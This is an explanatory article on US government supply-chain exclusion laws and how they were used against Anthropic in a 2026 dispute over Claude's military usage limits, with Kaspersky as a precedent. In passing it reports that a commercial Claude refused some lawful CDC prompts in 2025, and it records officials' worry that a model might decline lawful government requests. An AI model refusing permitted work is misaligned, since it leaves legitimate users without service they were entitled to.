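# Government supply-chain blacklisting as leverage over AI companies' safety policies

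## Background: how governments shut out suppliers, and the 2026 dispute over Claude

Supply-chain exclusion is a government decision to bar a supplier's products from some or all public contracts because of a security risk. It can apply at any tier of the supply chain, including the government's own purchases and those its contractors make to serve it. An exclusion is based on a designation, the formal finding that a named company or product is a supply-chain risk.

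Congress wrote the US versions of this power mainly with foreign spies and saboteurs in mind. In March 2026 the Defense Department turned two of them on an American company, Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude. Anthropic had refused to drop two limits on what the military could do with Claude. The Department had used the model since 2024, and it now declared the company a risk to its supply chain. (A September 2025 executive order gave the Defense Department a second name, Department of War, which appears in the titles of the court cases and in many of the documents.)

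The dispute matters beyond one company's contracts because it was over a safety policy. If exclusion can make an AI developer drop a rule it set for its own product, an administration can change how AI is governed without a new law from Congress. The same pressure could in principle push a careless developer to accept limits it doesn't want.

### How the government buys, and how it stops buying

A federal agency buying a complex system usually signs with a prime contractor, which answers to the government for the whole job. The prime contractor hires subcontractors, which may hire subcontractors of their own. The prime contractor must pass some of the government's terms on to its subcontractors. These terms are called flow-down clauses, and they let an agency bind companies with which it has no contract.

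An AI model can enter the military supply chain at several points. The Defense Department had a direct agreement with Anthropic, but it also used Claude through other companies' platforms. Defense contractors sold the government products that had Claude built in, or that they had made with Anthropic's technology, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in one of the two lawsuits that Anthropic later brought. An official who wants Claude out of military work therefore has to decide how far down the supply chain to go. A ban could cover only uses close to combat, such as a targeting system, or extend to an engineer at an aircraft supplier who asks Claude to check some code.

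The measures open to an agency can be roughly ranked by severity. The mildest is to buy from someone else. No company has a right to government business, and Anthropic has never claimed one. A contracting officer can also reject a bidder as not "responsible", for instance because of a poor record of integrity, but that judgment concerns the award at hand.

An agency can go further and end a contract it already has. Procurement rules let it do this "for convenience" whenever officials judge that ending the contract serves the government's interest, even if the contractor has done nothing wrong. The contractor generally recovers the cost of the work it has done but loses the profit it expected on the rest. If the contractor has broken the agreement, the agency can terminate for cause. The agency can also negotiate with a prime contractor to take a particular subcontractor off a job. The Defense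 Department therefore had ways to remove Claude from its own contracts and its contractors' work without any finding about security, though it would have had to go through the contracts one by one.

Debarment is the ordinary procedure for barring a contractor from all federal awards. It applies across the executive branch and usually lasts no more than three years. The regulations list the grounds, such as fraud or a serious failure to perform, and entitle the company to notice and a chance to respond. Officials may debar a company only to protect the government, not as punishment.

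Supply-chain exclusion depends instead on what could happen to a government system if the product is in it. Under 10 U.S.C. § 3252 (Section 3252), the Secretary of Defense can keep a supplier out of covered systems, meaning information systems for intelligence, command, weapons and similar national security work. Under 41 U.S.C. § 4713 (Section 4713), which Congress passed as part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA), the head of each agency has a comparable power over a broader range of information technology. In an emergency, the agency head can use this power before notifying the company.

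The most severe measure is the secondary boycott, an order that third parties stop dealing with the target even in business unrelated to the government. The district court found nothing in Section 3252 that would let a Secretary order one. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had announced one in a social media post, but a government lawyer later conceded in court that the post had no legal effect, S&P Global reported.

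These measures are not in strict order of severity. Debarment shuts a company out of every federal agency, while an exclusion under Section 3252 shuts it out of only one department's sensitive systems. But companies are typically debarred for cheating or performing badly, whereas a supply-chain designation is an official finding that a company endangers national security. Customers are likely to notice that difference even if they have never read either statute.

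### Usage policies, safety training and release rules

A usage policy is the set of contract terms in which an AI company says what its model may not be used for. A customer who ignores these terms is in breach of contract, and if the company finds out, it can object, stop the service or sue.

Through safety training, a developer makes a model refuse certain requests, whatever a particular customer has signed. For example, Anthropic has blocked Claude from helping to make biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons, according to the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the federal appeals court's ruling in Anthropic's other lawsuit. Anthropic also trains Claude on a written set of principles, which it calls a constitution, about matters such as weighing helpfulness against harm. Commercial versions of Claude also have monitoring software that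 looks for harmful activity as it happens and can sometimes step in. Claude Gov, the version Anthropic built for national security customers, has a much weaker monitor. It records risk scores for users' prompts, but it cannot block anything and Anthropic cannot see the scores.

A lab's rules on when to release a model are also a separate matter. Under these rules, the lab commits to running certain tests and having certain protections in place before it releases a more capable model to anyone. Anthropic calls its version the Responsible Scaling Policy. Customers do not sign such a document, and it covers how dangerous the model is in general, not what one buyer intends to do with it.

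Anthropic's two limits on military use were terms of a usage policy. The district court described them as purely contractual, saying that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and could not directly see how the Department used the model. The D.C. Circuit emphasized training, observing that Anthropic encodes restrictions into Claude and that these had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked.

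Both descriptions have some merit. In 2025, an ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency. The refusals were unrelated to the two military limits, and Anthropic worked with the agency's suppliers to fix the problem. Still, an official who has seen Claude decline a lawful request from a government laboratory has some reason to wonder whether it might one day refuse requests that conflict with a contract term Anthropic cares about. The record contains no instance of this happening with either limit.

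### From first use to designation

US intelligence and defense agencies started using Claude in 2024, and the military used it in connection with actual operations, according to an appeals court order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). The Defense Department had Claude Gov from March 2025. Its counterintelligence agency granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after vetting the company for 18 months. In July 2025 the Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. A month later the General Services Administration, which buys for the whole government, arranged to offer Claude to all three branches.

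Throughout this time, the Department's users worked under a looser usage policy than the commercial one. By January 2026 it allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but it had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. The district court found that the Department had identified no supply-chain risk from Anthropic before March 2, 2026.

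The dispute began in autumn 2025 over a plan to put Claude on GenAI.mil, the Department's platform for giving its staff access to commercial AI models. The Department told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and accept a new term allowing the Department and its contractors to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to give up most of the restrictions but kept two. From December 4 until early March, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the under secretary for research and engineering, Emil Michael, argued about the terms by email and exchanged draft contract language. Amodei offered more than once to help the Department move to another supplier if it preferred one.

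While they negotiated, Hegseth made the demand general policy. In his memorandum of January 9, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026), he gave officials 180 days to add standard "any lawful use" language to every Department contract for AI services. He wrote that the Department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". In the same paragraph he ruled out models with ideological "tuning" that interferes with truthful answers. This objection was about training, so the memorandum addressed models' behavior as well as contract terms. Hegseth also told commanders that moving too slowly was a greater danger than "imperfect alignment".

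He did not name Anthropic, and the term was to go into everyone's contracts. This favors the government because it suggests that the Department wanted the clause for its own sake before the public dispute peaked.

Amodei explained the two limits most fully on February 26, in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), and gave a different kind of reason for each. He defined fully autonomous weapons as those that select and engage targets with no human involved. The D.C. Circuit's opinion gives an example in which Claude classifies an object as a military target, concludes that the conditions for attacking it hold, and launches the strike. Amodei did not reject such weapons in principle and thought they might prove critical to national defense. He called the partly autonomous weapons now used in Ukraine vital. He objected to fully autonomous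 weapons because today's models are too unreliable for the job and the oversight such weapons would need does not exist. He wrote that Anthropic had offered to work with the Department on reliability, but the Department had not taken up the offer.

Amodei accepted lawful foreign intelligence and counterintelligence work but refused domestic mass surveillance, including the kind that is legal. He gave the example of commercial records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations, which agencies can buy without a warrant. Each record reveals little, but a powerful model could combine them into a full picture of any person's life, and do it for the whole population.

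An "any lawful use" clause therefore removes most of the surveillance limit's effect, which lies in cases where the law permits something that Anthropic thinks it should forbid. Only a change in the law would resolve Anthropic's objection to surveillance, but its objection to autonomous weapons is partly about engineering, so better models could eventually resolve it.

On February 24 Amodei and colleagues met Hegseth. By Anthropic's account, which the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but added that other vendors had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over the Department. He then said that if Anthropic did not accept "all lawful uses" by 5 p.m. on Friday, February 27, the Department would designate it a supply-chain risk. It might instead use the Defense Production Act, a law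 for directing private industry in the interest of national defense, to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei refused publicly in the February 26 statement and again offered to help with a smooth transition to another provider.

At 3:47 p.m. on the day of the deadline, President Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" in a post on Truth Social, his social media platform. He ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology immediately, but gave agencies such as the Defense Department six months to phase it out. He threatened civil and criminal consequences if Anthropic did not help during the phase-out.

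A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted on X, accusing Anthropic of arrogance, betrayal and "sanctimonious rhetoric", and of trying to seize a veto over military operations. He directed the Department to designate the company and announced the secondary boycott, under which anyone who did business with the US military was to have no commercial dealings with Anthropic. He also required Anthropic to keep serving the Department for up to six months. News of an agreement between the Department and OpenAI, a rival developer, came out the same day.

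Michael's four-page risk analysis is dated March 2, after the announcement. Two other officials recommended the designation, and Hegseth signed it on March 3. On the morning of March 4, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Later that day, Anthropic received formal notice that it was a supply-chain risk under both Section 3252 and Section 4713. According to the case summary in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the Department went on to end its agreements with the company, start taking Claude off its systems and forbid its contractors to hire Anthropic as a subcontractor.

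The Section 3252 letter was much narrower than Hegseth's post. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) read it as covering Claude only where customers used it as a direct part of Defense Department contracts, leaving those customers free to use it for everything else.

### The reasons each side gave

The government's strongest argument is about dependence. Armed forces that build a model into their planning have to know that it will work when they need it. If the supplier keeps control over some lawful uses, someone will eventually have to decide whether a particular operation falls under the limit, possibly during the operation. Joel Thayer, a senior fellow at the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, filed a brief supporting the government in the appeals court. After the district court's ruling, he argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer,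 2026) that the judge had given too little weight to the operational uncertainty that arises when the vendor of a critical AI system reserves control over lawful military uses.

Officials pointed to two episodes. Michael said in a sworn declaration that at the December 4 meeting, Anthropic's leaders told the Department it would have to call them in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the limits. He also said that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a military operation while talking to one of the Department's software suppliers. The D.C. Circuit took the dispute over that operation seriously because, in its view, the dispute left the Department unsure whether Claude would perform as intended.

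The Department also made a technical argument. Michael wrote in his memorandum that AI models are "acutely vulnerable to manipulation" and that the Department would be running "a black box controlled by a hostile party". The Department's first court filing described Anthropic's access to its warfighting infrastructure as an unacceptable risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon files first rebuttal to Anthropic lawsuit*. Underlying all of this was a claim about democracy, that elected officials and the law, rather than a company's terms of service, should decide what the armed forces may do. Hegseth put this crudely in his post, but the claim does not depend on his tone.

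Anthropic's reply began by agreeing with much of this. Amodei wrote that military decisions belong to the military and that the company had never wanted a part in them. He said its limits applied to broad areas of use rather than individual operations. He also wrote that the Department had worked under these limits since it began using Claude and that, as far as Anthropic knew, they had not hindered its work. The Department could choose another supplier, he added, if it now wanted one without them.

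Anthropic rejected the idea that declining to sell a product for a purpose it considered unsafe made it a potential saboteur. It gave evidence that it could not sabotage Claude even if it wanted to. Once the Department is running a model, Anthropic cannot access, change or shut it down, and the Department and its cloud providers test each new version before anyone relies on it. Amodei also pointed out that the two threats contradicted each other, since one treated Anthropic as a security risk and the other treated Claude as essential to national security.

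On the technical question, the evidence favors Anthropic. By August the government had backed away from the claim of backdoor access and conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model. It argued instead that it could not trust this particular company. The two episodes are harder to judge. Amodei had told the Department before the designation that Anthropic did not object to the use of Claude in the operation in question, which makes that incident look like weak grounds for distrust. The real-time call is more awkward for the company. Anthropic may have meant it as a concession that would allow exceptions to a flat prohibition in an emergency, but to a commander, having to phone a supplier for an exception would look a lot like a veto.

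The argument from dependence holds without the technical claims, but alone it only justifies ending reliance on Claude, which milder measures can do. The administrative law blog Notice & Comment drew the same contrast when it described the Department as invoking a rarely used statute rather than winding down the relationship through ordinary procurement channels. Those channels would remove Claude from other companies' products and services only slowly and piecemeal. This is probably the best practical reason for an exclusion that does not assume Anthropic would sabotage its own model.

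The courts have split. On August 27, 2026, the district court in California held the designation under Section 3252 unlawful. On September 25, a divided panel of the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under Section 4713. Anthropic's petition for a rehearing by the full appeals court was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would grant it.

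## The exclusion laws: who decides, what must be found, what is barred

The two courts that disagreed about Anthropic's designation were applying different statutes. The Secretary of Defense can use Section 3252 without warning the supplier, while the broader Section 4713 normally gives the supplier 30 days to respond. Separately, 41 U.S.C. § 1323 allows three senior officials to issue orders that can bind many agencies at once. Congress has also banned some suppliers by naming them in legislation.

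The harm a designation does to a company depends on which law the government uses and how broadly that law applies. In May 2026, the government and Anthropic still disagreed about what the government had forbidden, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026).

### Section 3252: the Defense Department's sensitive systems

Congress passed the original version of this power in December 2010, as section 806 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2011. According to the Northern District of California's August ruling for Anthropic in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), lawmakers worried that the globalization of the information technology industry had exposed the Department's networks to attack. In 2018 Congress wrote the power into the U.S. Code, where it later became Section 3252.

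The U.S. Code's *Requirements for information relating to supply chain risk* currently gives the power to exclude suppliers to four officials, the Secretary of Defense and the Secretaries of the Army, Navy and Air Force. Before excluding a supplier, the official must consult procurement or other relevant staff and make two findings in writing: that national security requires the exclusion as a way to reduce supply-chain risk, and that no milder measure is reasonably available. The official must then notify the congressional defense committees, and sometimes the intelligence committees. The notice must summarize the risk assessment and explain which milder measures the official considered and why they were rejected.

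Congress defined supply-chain risk here as the danger that an "adversary" may sabotage a covered system, maliciously add an unwanted function to it or otherwise subvert it, in order to spy on, disrupt or degrade it. The tampering can happen at any stage from design to maintenance. A central dispute in the Anthropic litigation is whether a supplier that openly insists on its contract terms can fit this definition.

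The procedure was stricter until December 2024. The Secretary first needed a joint recommendation from the Department's acquisition chief and its chief information officer, who had to conclude, based on an assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, that there was a "significant" risk to a covered system. The acquisition chief also had to concur in the Secretary's written findings, and the Secretary could not delegate the decision below the level of a military service's top acquisition official. Congress deleted these requirements a little over a year before the Department used the power on Anthropic. The Department's regulations still require the intelligence assessment, as the Northern District of California pointed out, but the Department can amend its regulations without Congress. The main restraints left in the statute are the Secretary's written findings and the notice to Congress.

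Section 3252 does not require the official to tell the supplier about the case against it or let it reply. The official can also limit disclosure of the reasons for an exclusion after finding that disclosing them would endanger national security more than withholding them. In that case, nobody can challenge the decision in a bid protest, the procedure companies use to contest contract awards.

The power applies only to "national security systems", which Congress defined in another statute, 44 U.S.C. § 3552. These include intelligence, command and weapons systems, systems that handle classified information, and systems critical to the direct fulfillment of military or intelligence missions. The mission-critical category excludes routine administrative and business applications, such as payroll, finance, logistics and personnel management.

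The official can also act against a supplier of parts for such a system. The U.S. Code calls these parts "covered items of supply" and defines them as information technology that the buyer intends to include in a covered system and whose loss of integrity could put that system at risk. The Department's procurement rules leave out equipment that a contractor acquires "incidental to a contract".

The official is also limited to "covered procurements", which are roughly those where supply-chain risk is a criterion for choosing the supplier or the contract contains a clause about it. In these procurements, the official can exclude a bidder that fails supply-chain standards or gets an unacceptable rating for supply-chain risk. The official can also refuse to let a prime contractor hire a particular subcontractor, or tell it to exclude that company, even if the subcontractor has not failed any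 standard or rating. This power over subcontractors is probably the one that matters most to AI labs, because they so often reach the military through other companies' products.

The Secretary cannot use the statute to keep a supplier out of other agencies, as the Northern District of California observed. Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, an analysis by a law firm that advises federal contractors, reports that the government's lawyers accepted even tighter limits in court. They said the designation applied only where Anthropic was a formal subcontractor on specific work for the Department. A contractor could still use Claude for commercial customers and other agencies, and could even use a generally licensed copy to write software for a national security system. The lawyers added that the Department could forbid that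 last use too, but only under an authority other than the Section 3252 designation.

The Department's internal instructions went further. On March 5 its chief information officer told staff to remove Anthropic's products from "all DoW systems and networks" within 180 days and to write this restriction into all current and future contracts with defense companies. Section 3252 alone could not authorize an instruction that broad, because most of the Department's office software is not part of a covered system.

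An exclusion under Section 3252 has no expiry date, and the statute does not require anyone to review it. The Secretary of Energy has a related power to protect nuclear weapons and similar systems, but the U.S. Code limits special bans under that power to two years.

### Section 4713: every agency, and most technology

Under Section 4713 the decision belongs to the agency head, who can delegate it only to officials near the top, no lower than one level below the deputy secretary. The ordinary procedure, in the U.S. Code's *Authorities relating to mitigating supply chain risks*, runs as follows:

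1. The agency's chief acquisition officer and chief information officer jointly recommend action, on the ground that a procurement involves a "significant supply chain risk". They have to review any risk assessment that the government's information-sharing agency for supply-chain threats has made available.
2. The agency notifies the supplier and discloses as much of the basis for the recommendation as security and law enforcement allow. The supplier then has 30 days to submit information and argument against it.
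3. The agency head considers the response, consults the chief information security officer and decides in writing. The findings are the same two as in Section 3252, necessity and the lack of a reasonably available milder measure. The decision also has to specify its scope, including whether it covers one procurement or a whole class of them.
4. The agency head notifies a long list of congressional committees and party leaders. The notice includes the recommendation and an explanation of why milder measures would not work.

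If the agency head determines that an urgent national security interest requires immediate action, the supplier's chance to respond can come after the exclusion. The agency head can decide without having notified the supplier and can delay the main notice to Congress, but only as far as the urgent interest makes this necessary, and has to use the power within 60 days of the decision. Once the agency has dealt with the urgent interest, it must notify the supplier "as soon as practicable", consider the response promptly and change the decision where the response warrants it, along with completing any other steps it postponed. It also has to notify Congress within seven days of taking any procurement action. The emergency provision doesn't expressly allow the agency head to delay the joint recommendation, so the two officials probably still have to produce one at the start, though the wording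 leaves some room for argument.

The definition of supply-chain risk is also broader than in Section 3252. The threat can come from "any person", not only an adversary. The list of harmful acts includes extracting data, and its final catch-all covers manipulating a product, while Section 3252's covers subverting a system. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology trade association CCIA, recounts that a D.C. Circuit majority read this definition, over a dissent, as requiring no bad motive.

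The biggest practical difference is in the products the law covers. Section 4713 applies to "covered articles", which include all information technology, cloud services of every type, telecommunications equipment, and any hardware, software or service with "embedded or incidental" information technology. Almost any AI product would probably qualify. The definition also includes the processing of Controlled Unclassified Information, which the government protects but doesn't classify, whether on a federal computer or a contractor's. An agency can therefore have a say over software that a contractor uses in its own offices to handle this information.

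As under Section 3252, the agency head can act only during a covered procurement, but more purchases qualify. A purchase is covered if the agency considered supply-chain risk when judging whether a bidder was "responsible", a judgment agencies make about bidders anyway. The council of officials that writes federal procurement rules can add categories. The agency head can also reject a bidder as not responsible on supply-chain grounds, an action Section 3252 does not list.

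A determination under Section 4713 authorizes these procurement actions but is not itself one of them. According to the D.C. Circuit's September opinion, once the agency head has made the determination, the agency may take all the procurement actions it covers, such as refusing to contract with the supplier or barring subcontracts that use the supplier for the agency's work. Early in Anthropic's case, in an order of April 8, the court asked the parties whether the Department had taken any specific covered procurement action. The distinction may not matter much to customers, since a company is likely to hesitate over a supplier as soon as it reads about the determination.

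Each agency head decides only for that agency, so the Defense Secretary's determination does not bind the Department of Veterans Affairs, although another agency head could make a similar one. Within the Defense Department, the 2026 notice was about as broad as the statute allows. According to Anthropic's *Petition for Review*, which opened the D.C. Circuit case, the notice applied to every Anthropic product that counts as a covered article and was to last until the Department changed or ended it in writing.

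Agency heads must review their determinations every year and amend the resulting exclusions "as appropriate". A supplier can use each review to ask for relief, but the agency does not have to renew an exclusion to keep it in force. The power to exclude suppliers expires on December 31, 2033. Congress did not say whether exclusions made before then would also expire.

### Orders that cover several agencies

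The 2018 act that created Section 4713 also created the Federal Acquisition Security Council, with officials from agencies such as the Defense, Homeland Security, Justice and Commerce Departments. An official from the White House budget office chairs it. The council can recommend two kinds of order under Section 1323 (*Functions and authorities* in the U.S. Code). An exclusion order keeps a supplier or product out of agencies' purchases, including subcontracts. A removal order requires agencies to remove a product from their information systems. Sections 3252 and 4713 do not provide for removal orders, although an agency can presumably uninstall software from its own computers without a special law.

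The council cannot issue the orders itself. The Secretary of Homeland Security decides for civilian agencies, the Secretary of Defense for the Defense Department and most national security systems, and the Director of National Intelligence for the intelligence agencies and their most sensitive systems. If all three issue orders that together amount to a government-wide exclusion, the General Services Administration helps remove the supplier or product from the government's shared purchasing contracts.

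The council has to explain its recommendation, including why milder measures would not work, and the supplier gets 30 days to oppose it before an official decides. Unlike Section 4713, Section 1323 has no emergency exception. A Defense Secretary who wants to act quickly therefore has good reason to avoid Section 1323, which also requires the council's recommendation first. Mayer Brown's *Pentagon Designates Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026), a law firm's guide for contractors, notes that Section 3252 requires no such recommendation. Section 4713 doesn't require one either. As of April, the government had not issued a FASCSA exclusion order against Anthropic, according to Wiley Connect, though people often call the 2026 designation a FASCSA designation because Section 4713 is part of that act.

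Where practicable, the council's notice should also describe steps the supplier could take that might lead the council to withdraw its recommendation. This provision is presumably meant to let a company fix a security flaw or cut ties with a suspect parent. But it also gives the government a formal way to tell a company what it would have to change, which could in principle include a usage policy. The council decides whether to offer such steps, and no court can review that decision.

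Contractors learn of these orders through a flow-down clause in their contracts. According to a March 10 note by Mayer Brown (2026), the clause requires a contractor to make a "reasonable inquiry" into whether it has supplied the government with a banned product or used one while performing a contract. If it has, it must report this within three business days and send a plan for dealing with it within ten. It can ask for a waiver for an individual program. Use unrelated to federal work remains lawful, according to the firm's earlier guide.

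The council's orders use the same definitions of supply-chain risk and covered article as Section 4713, according to the U.S. Code. Neither system allows foreign ownership alone as grounds for excluding a company that otherwise qualifies for government contracts.

### Bans written by Congress, and the list of Chinese military companies

Congress itself named the companies to exclude in section 889 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2019, the same act that put Section 3252's predecessor into the U.S. Code. Section 889 covers telecommunications equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. It also covers video surveillance and telecommunications equipment from Hytera, Hikvision and Dahua when the equipment serves security purposes such as protecting government buildings. No official has to find that any of these companies is a risk, or consider a milder measure. The Secretary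 of Defense can add other providers of such equipment or services after consulting the Director of National Intelligence or the head of the FBI, but only if the Secretary reasonably believes that the Chinese government owns, controls or is otherwise connected to the provider.

Section 889 bars agencies from buying anything that uses the banned equipment as a substantial or essential component, or as critical technology. It also bars them from contracting with a company that uses such equipment in this way anywhere in its own business, even in work unrelated to the government. A company that wants federal contracts therefore has to check its own offices and networks. The law makes some exceptions, such as for equipment that cannot route or read user data, and officials can grant waivers.

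The second prohibition makes section 889 the closest lawful parallel to Hegseth's secondary boycott. His version was still broader, since section 889 leaves contractors free to sell to Huawei. More importantly, Congress passed section 889 and explicitly extended its ban to contractors' private business. Sections 3252 and 4713 contain no comparable language.

Congress still writes bans of this type. In June 2026 the House Armed Services Committee approved an amendment that would bar the Defense Department and its contractors from buying or using Chinese-made optical fiber, according to Ripon Advance's *Harrigan nails down five amendments in committee-approved 2027 NDAA* (2026).

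Section 1260H of the 2021 defense act requires the Defense Department to list each year the "Chinese military companies" that operate directly or indirectly in the United States. A company qualifies if, for example, the Chinese military owns or controls it, or if it contributes to China's defense industry under the Chinese government's policy of merging civilian and military technology. The Department does not have to find that the company's products threaten any particular system.

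Being on the list originally had no direct effect on procurement, though it could scare off investors and customers. Congress later passed section 805 of the 2024 defense act, which bars the Department from contracting with listed companies starting June 30, 2026, and from buying their goods and services through other companies starting June 30, 2027. The section exempts components.

### The authorities side by side

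| Authority | Who decides | What they must find | Steps before it takes effect | What it bars | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 3252 | Secretary of Defense, Army, Navy or Air Force | Exclusion is necessary to reduce the risk that an adversary subverts a covered system; no milder measure is reasonably available | Consultation, written determination, notice to Congress; no notice to the supplier | The supplier's role, as contractor or subcontractor, in procurements for covered systems | No end date; no required review |
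| Section 4713 | Head of each executive agency | Exclusion is necessary to reduce the risk that any person manipulates a covered article; no milder measure is reasonably available | Joint recommendation, notice and 30 days to respond, written determination, notice to Congress; response can come later if urgent | The supplier's role in that agency's covered procurements of nearly any information technology | No end date; yearly review; power expires at the end of 2033 |
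| Section 1323 | Homeland Security Secretary, Defense Secretary or Director of National Intelligence, each for certain agencies | Same definition of risk; the council must explain why milder measures would not work | Council recommendation, notice and 30 days to respond | Purchases from the supplier, use of its products in contract work, or products already in agency systems | Until an official rescinds the order; yearly review |
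| Section 889 | Congress; the Defense Secretary can add companies linked to the Chinese government | Nothing for the named companies | Legislation | Purchases of the equipment, and contracts with companies that use it | Until Congress changes the law |
| Section 1260H | Defense Department | The company is a Chinese military company operating in the United States | Yearly list, sent to Congress | Nothing alone; section 805 bars Defense Department purchases | While the company is on the list |

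### An example: a model inside logistics software

Suppose an American AI lab licenses its model to a software company, which builds it into a program that predicts when spare parts will run out and schedules deliveries. The company sells the program to Defense Department depots, the Department of Veterans Affairs and private freight firms. Its engineers also use the model to write code. The Secretary of Defense now wants the model removed and is prepared to make the necessary findings about the lab.

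Under Section 3252, the Secretary must first determine whether the depots' computer system is covered. If the system orders truck parts over an ordinary unclassified network, it probably is not, because Congress excluded routine business uses such as logistics from the mission-critical category. In that case, the Secretary could not bar the model from the system under this law. If the same program runs on a classified network, or is part of a command system that sends ammunition to units in combat, the Secretary could direct the software company to exclude the lab from its subcontractors for that system, provided the contract has a supply-chain clause or the purchase qualifies in some other way.

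Even then, the software company might object that the lab is not its subcontractor, because the company pays for a standard commercial license as thousands of other customers do. The government's courtroom statements about formal subcontractors would help the company. But the model is part of the product the Department is buying, which makes this case harder than that of an engineer using a coding tool. If a court accepted the company's argument, labs could avoid much of Section 3252 by selling through ordinary licenses, so the government would have a strong reason to oppose it.

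Section 4713 would let the Secretary reach the unclassified depots as well. The program is software and the model is embedded in it, so both fall easily within the definition of covered articles. If the purchase counts as a covered procurement, the Secretary could tell the company to supply the depots with a version without the lab's model. The company could keep its contract if it switched to another model. Veterans Affairs could go on using the original version unless its own Secretary made a separate determination, and the freight firms would not be affected.

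How Section 4713 applies to the engineers' coding is less certain. Writing general code for all the company's customers looks like the contractor's own business. But if the engineers paste protected depot data into the model to test the program, they are processing Controlled Unclassified Information on a contractor's system, which Congress included in the definition of a covered article. The Department would then have a plausible basis for excluding the lab from that part of the work.

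An order under Section 1323 could cover the depots and Veterans Affairs together, but only if the council recommended it and both the Defense and Homeland Security Secretaries acted. The company would have to look for the model in everything it had supplied under federal contracts, report what it found, and replace the model or seek a waiver. A removal order would also require the agencies to remove the model from programs they had already installed. The freight firms could still buy the original version.

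The Department cannot use the section 1260H list against this lab, because the lab is not a Chinese military company. If the lab were a listed Chinese company, the Department could not buy the model from it directly. The Department could still buy the logistics program with the model inside only if the model counted as a component, which section 805 exempts. That exemption is easier to apply to a chip in a radio than to a model that performs most of a program's functions.

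Section 889 does not apply either, since a language model is not telecommunications or video surveillance equipment and Congress has not named the lab. Congress could pass a similar law naming the lab. If that law copied section 889's second prohibition, the software company would have to stop relying on the model throughout its own business, including for writing code, or give up its federal contracts.

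## How the tools were used on technology vendors before 2026

Before the dispute with Anthropic, the US government had publicly excluded or blacklisted technology vendors from Russia, China and Switzerland. In the main cases, officials used related laws rather than Section 3252 or Section 4713, and several of the vendors sued.

### Kaspersky

Kaspersky Lab, a Moscow-based company, was by its own account one of the world's four largest cybersecurity vendors in 2017, when US officials began warning about it because they feared the Russian government could use its antivirus software to get into federal computers. *Kaspersky Lab, Inc. v. United States Department of Homeland Security* (Tatel, 2018), the D.C. Circuit's opinion in the company's lawsuit, recounts the reasons a Homeland Security official gave Congress. Some Kaspersky officials had ties to Russian intelligence, and Russian law let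 the intelligence agencies demand the company's help and intercept data crossing Russian networks. Antivirus software also needs deep access to a computer, and an intruder who controlled the software would have the same access.

One expert told a House subcommittee that Kaspersky could give Russia access passively, without "willful complicity". When Senator Marco Rubio asked the heads of six intelligence agencies whether they would install Kaspersky software on their own computers, all six said no. The court did not rely on proof that the software had caused harm, and it accepted that Congress could not know whether it ever would.

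In September 2017 the acting Secretary of Homeland Security ordered most federal agencies to start removing Kaspersky-branded products within 90 days. She acted under a power, separate from procurement law, to issue binding directives about threats to federal information systems. Kaspersky had about two months to respond before the final decision. Congress passed its own ban while that process was still under way. Section 1634 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2018 barred the whole federal government from using any Kaspersky hardware, software or services from October 2018. The ban also covered national security systems, which the directive had exempted.

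Kaspersky argued that section 1634 was a bill of attainder, a law that punishes a named party without a trial, which the Constitution forbids. Section 1634 named Kaspersky, so the case depended on whether the ban was a punishment. The court gave most weight to whether the burden on the company was so disproportionate to the stated purpose that the purpose looked like a pretext. In November 2018 it ruled for the government, calling the ban "prophylactic, not punitive". It also dismissed the challenge to the directive, because striking down the directive would not help Kaspersky while the statute stood.

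Tatel emphasized that the government had stopped only its own use of the products and that everyone else remained free to buy them. He compared the ban to "a customer's decision to take its business elsewhere". That comparison would not fit the secondary boycott Hegseth announced in 2026, which also covered contractors' private business.

Another part of the opinion is more helpful to the government. Kaspersky had said that officials could have debarred it instead, with the usual procedural protections. Tatel replied that debarment would not make agencies remove software they already had, and would leave contractors free to buy the company's off-the-shelf products for use in federal work. An official who wants an AI model out of the supply chain could make the same argument, since contractors often buy access to models as a standard commercial product.

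Kaspersky also suggested that Congress could have let agencies keep its products if the company stopped operating in Russia. Tatel thought this would replace one burden with another, so he did not take Congress's failure to offer it as evidence of a wish to punish. In 2018 Kaspersky began moving the processing of some customers' data from Russia to Switzerland, but Congress left the ban in place. In 2024 the Commerce Department barred the company from selling its software to anyone in the United States.

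### Huawei and ZTE

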